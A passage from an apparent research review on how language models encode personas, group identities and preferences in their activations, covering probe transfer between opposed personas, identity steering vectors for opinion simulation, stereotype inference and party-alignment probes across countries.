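| Hard, as opposed to soft | About 0 | 0.29 |

Most other relations hardly changed. "Lawyer" stayed close to "attorney", and "kindness" stayed close to "goodness". This pattern fits groups that share considerations but weight them differently, if we treat similarity to "good" as a rough measure of weight. The changes were similar across eight models from four families (average correlation 0.84). They partly matched the differences between word embeddings trained separately on liberal and conservative texts (0.64).

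This pattern favours shared concepts over separate stores, at least for two political outlooks that people often write about. Separate stores could also produce it if each contained its own version of every axis, and Kozlowski and colleagues' method allows for that because they built the axes separately for each persona. But storing two nearly identical sets of concepts would waste the networks' limited capacity.

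Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on models without a persona, then applied them to models with one. The ratings of controversial statements became politically slanted. Persona prompts therefore seem to change the model's information about what is true as well as the weights.

### Preferences on a common scale

The personas in *Persona Perspectives* differ in their politics, but both are ordinary people. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* compares a more extreme pair, a helpful assistant and an evil character. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly chose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, coding and harmful requests. The researchers used these choices to give each task a preference score, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation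 of 0.87 with Gemma's preferences and 0.94 with Qwen's.

The researchers then applied the assistant's probe to other personas without retraining it. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, even though those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have predicted them worse than chance. For every pairing of the seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity between the two would explain.

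Steering confirmed that the direction affects choices. The researchers added the assistant's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. Across six personas, the chance of choosing a given task went from about 5% with the strongest steering against it to about 95% with the strongest steering towards it. In open-ended conversation, steering with the same direction could make the evil persona more evil.

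This is good evidence that opposed personas share machinery for marking an option as preferred. But in the small model, the shared part would be the final verdict V, not the considerations or weights behind it. Two separate value systems could both place their verdicts on one scale, because the same network has to turn either verdict into a choice. To show that personas share considerations, a researcher would need to find a direction that represents a consideration, such as how much harm an option avoids, and that keeps its meaning across personas while its effect on the verdict changes.

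The sharing is also partial. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences, and each probe remained biased towards the persona it came from. The personas are characters with preferences about tasks, so we can't use a survey to check whether their preferences are accurate.

### Adding a group to the activations

If a model has information about a group but barely uses it, one remedy is to strengthen that information inside the network. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of 500 simulated people moved apart in the middle layers and then closer together in the later ones. They infer that the effect of a persona prompt fades as the network processes it. Partisanship may be an exception, since *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) reports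 that it is spread across many directions at first and concentrated in fewer, more readable features in later layers.

To keep identities distinct, Wang and colleagues calculate a vector for each attribute, such as a religion or an employment status. They take the model's average activations when it plays someone with that attribute, subtract its average across all the alternatives, and add the result at chosen layers while the model answers. This brought the answers of four open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters closer to responses in the World Values Survey and made them more varied.

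The vectors come from the model's own role-play and contain no survey answers, which suggests that some of the missing information was already in the model. But the method also adds random noise to the vectors, has each simulated person answer in a randomly chosen language, and adds another vector trained on text in that language. The gain may therefore come partly from extra variety. Adding the noise without the identity vectors, or giving simulated people the wrong vectors, would show how much the identities contribute.

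The method also combines separate vectors for attributes such as age, religion and class, so it doesn't need a vector for each combination. If it gave accurate answers for combined groups, the model would be unlikely to store every combined identity separately, though it could still store each attribute separately.

An identity direction may also contain a stereotype. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations in which users stated their identity, then discussed food, hobbies or other topics associated with a different group. In all three small models they tested, such topics could shift the inferred gender away from the stated one. For example, Gemma 2 9B inferred that a man interested in clothing design was a woman. Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct this by steering the activations towards the stated identity. A probe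 can therefore detect a group in a model's activations even when the model has inferred the wrong one.

### Beyond American parties and small models

Most of these experiments use American party labels, which are common in training text and predict many opinions. Robbani's weak result for race and religion suggests that models may not represent other identities equally well.

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence from other countries. They trained probes on the policy positions of parties in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and found parts of each network that aligned with each party. They then gave the models descriptions of voters, measured how strongly each description activated those parts, and converted the results into vote shares. These vote shares were often closer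 to national election surveys than the models' output probabilities were.

The gains varied by country, party and model. In many of the countries, reading activations helped more when the description gave a voter's age, education or employment than when it gave their opinions. This suggests that models connect social groups with parties outside the United States too. However, the task was to predict which party a person chose, and people can vote for the same party for different reasons. Nourji (2026) extended the work on American politicians to the European Parliament, and also describes earlier research as centred on the United States.

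Most of these models are small because researchers need access to the activations, which the companies behind the leading assistants rarely give outsiders. Ball and colleagues used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Persona Perspectives* tests models with up to 70 billion and the study of opposed personas up to 122 billion, but neither compares its directions with the survey answers of real groups. Robbani makes that comparison but has run the patching experiments only on Mistral-7B.
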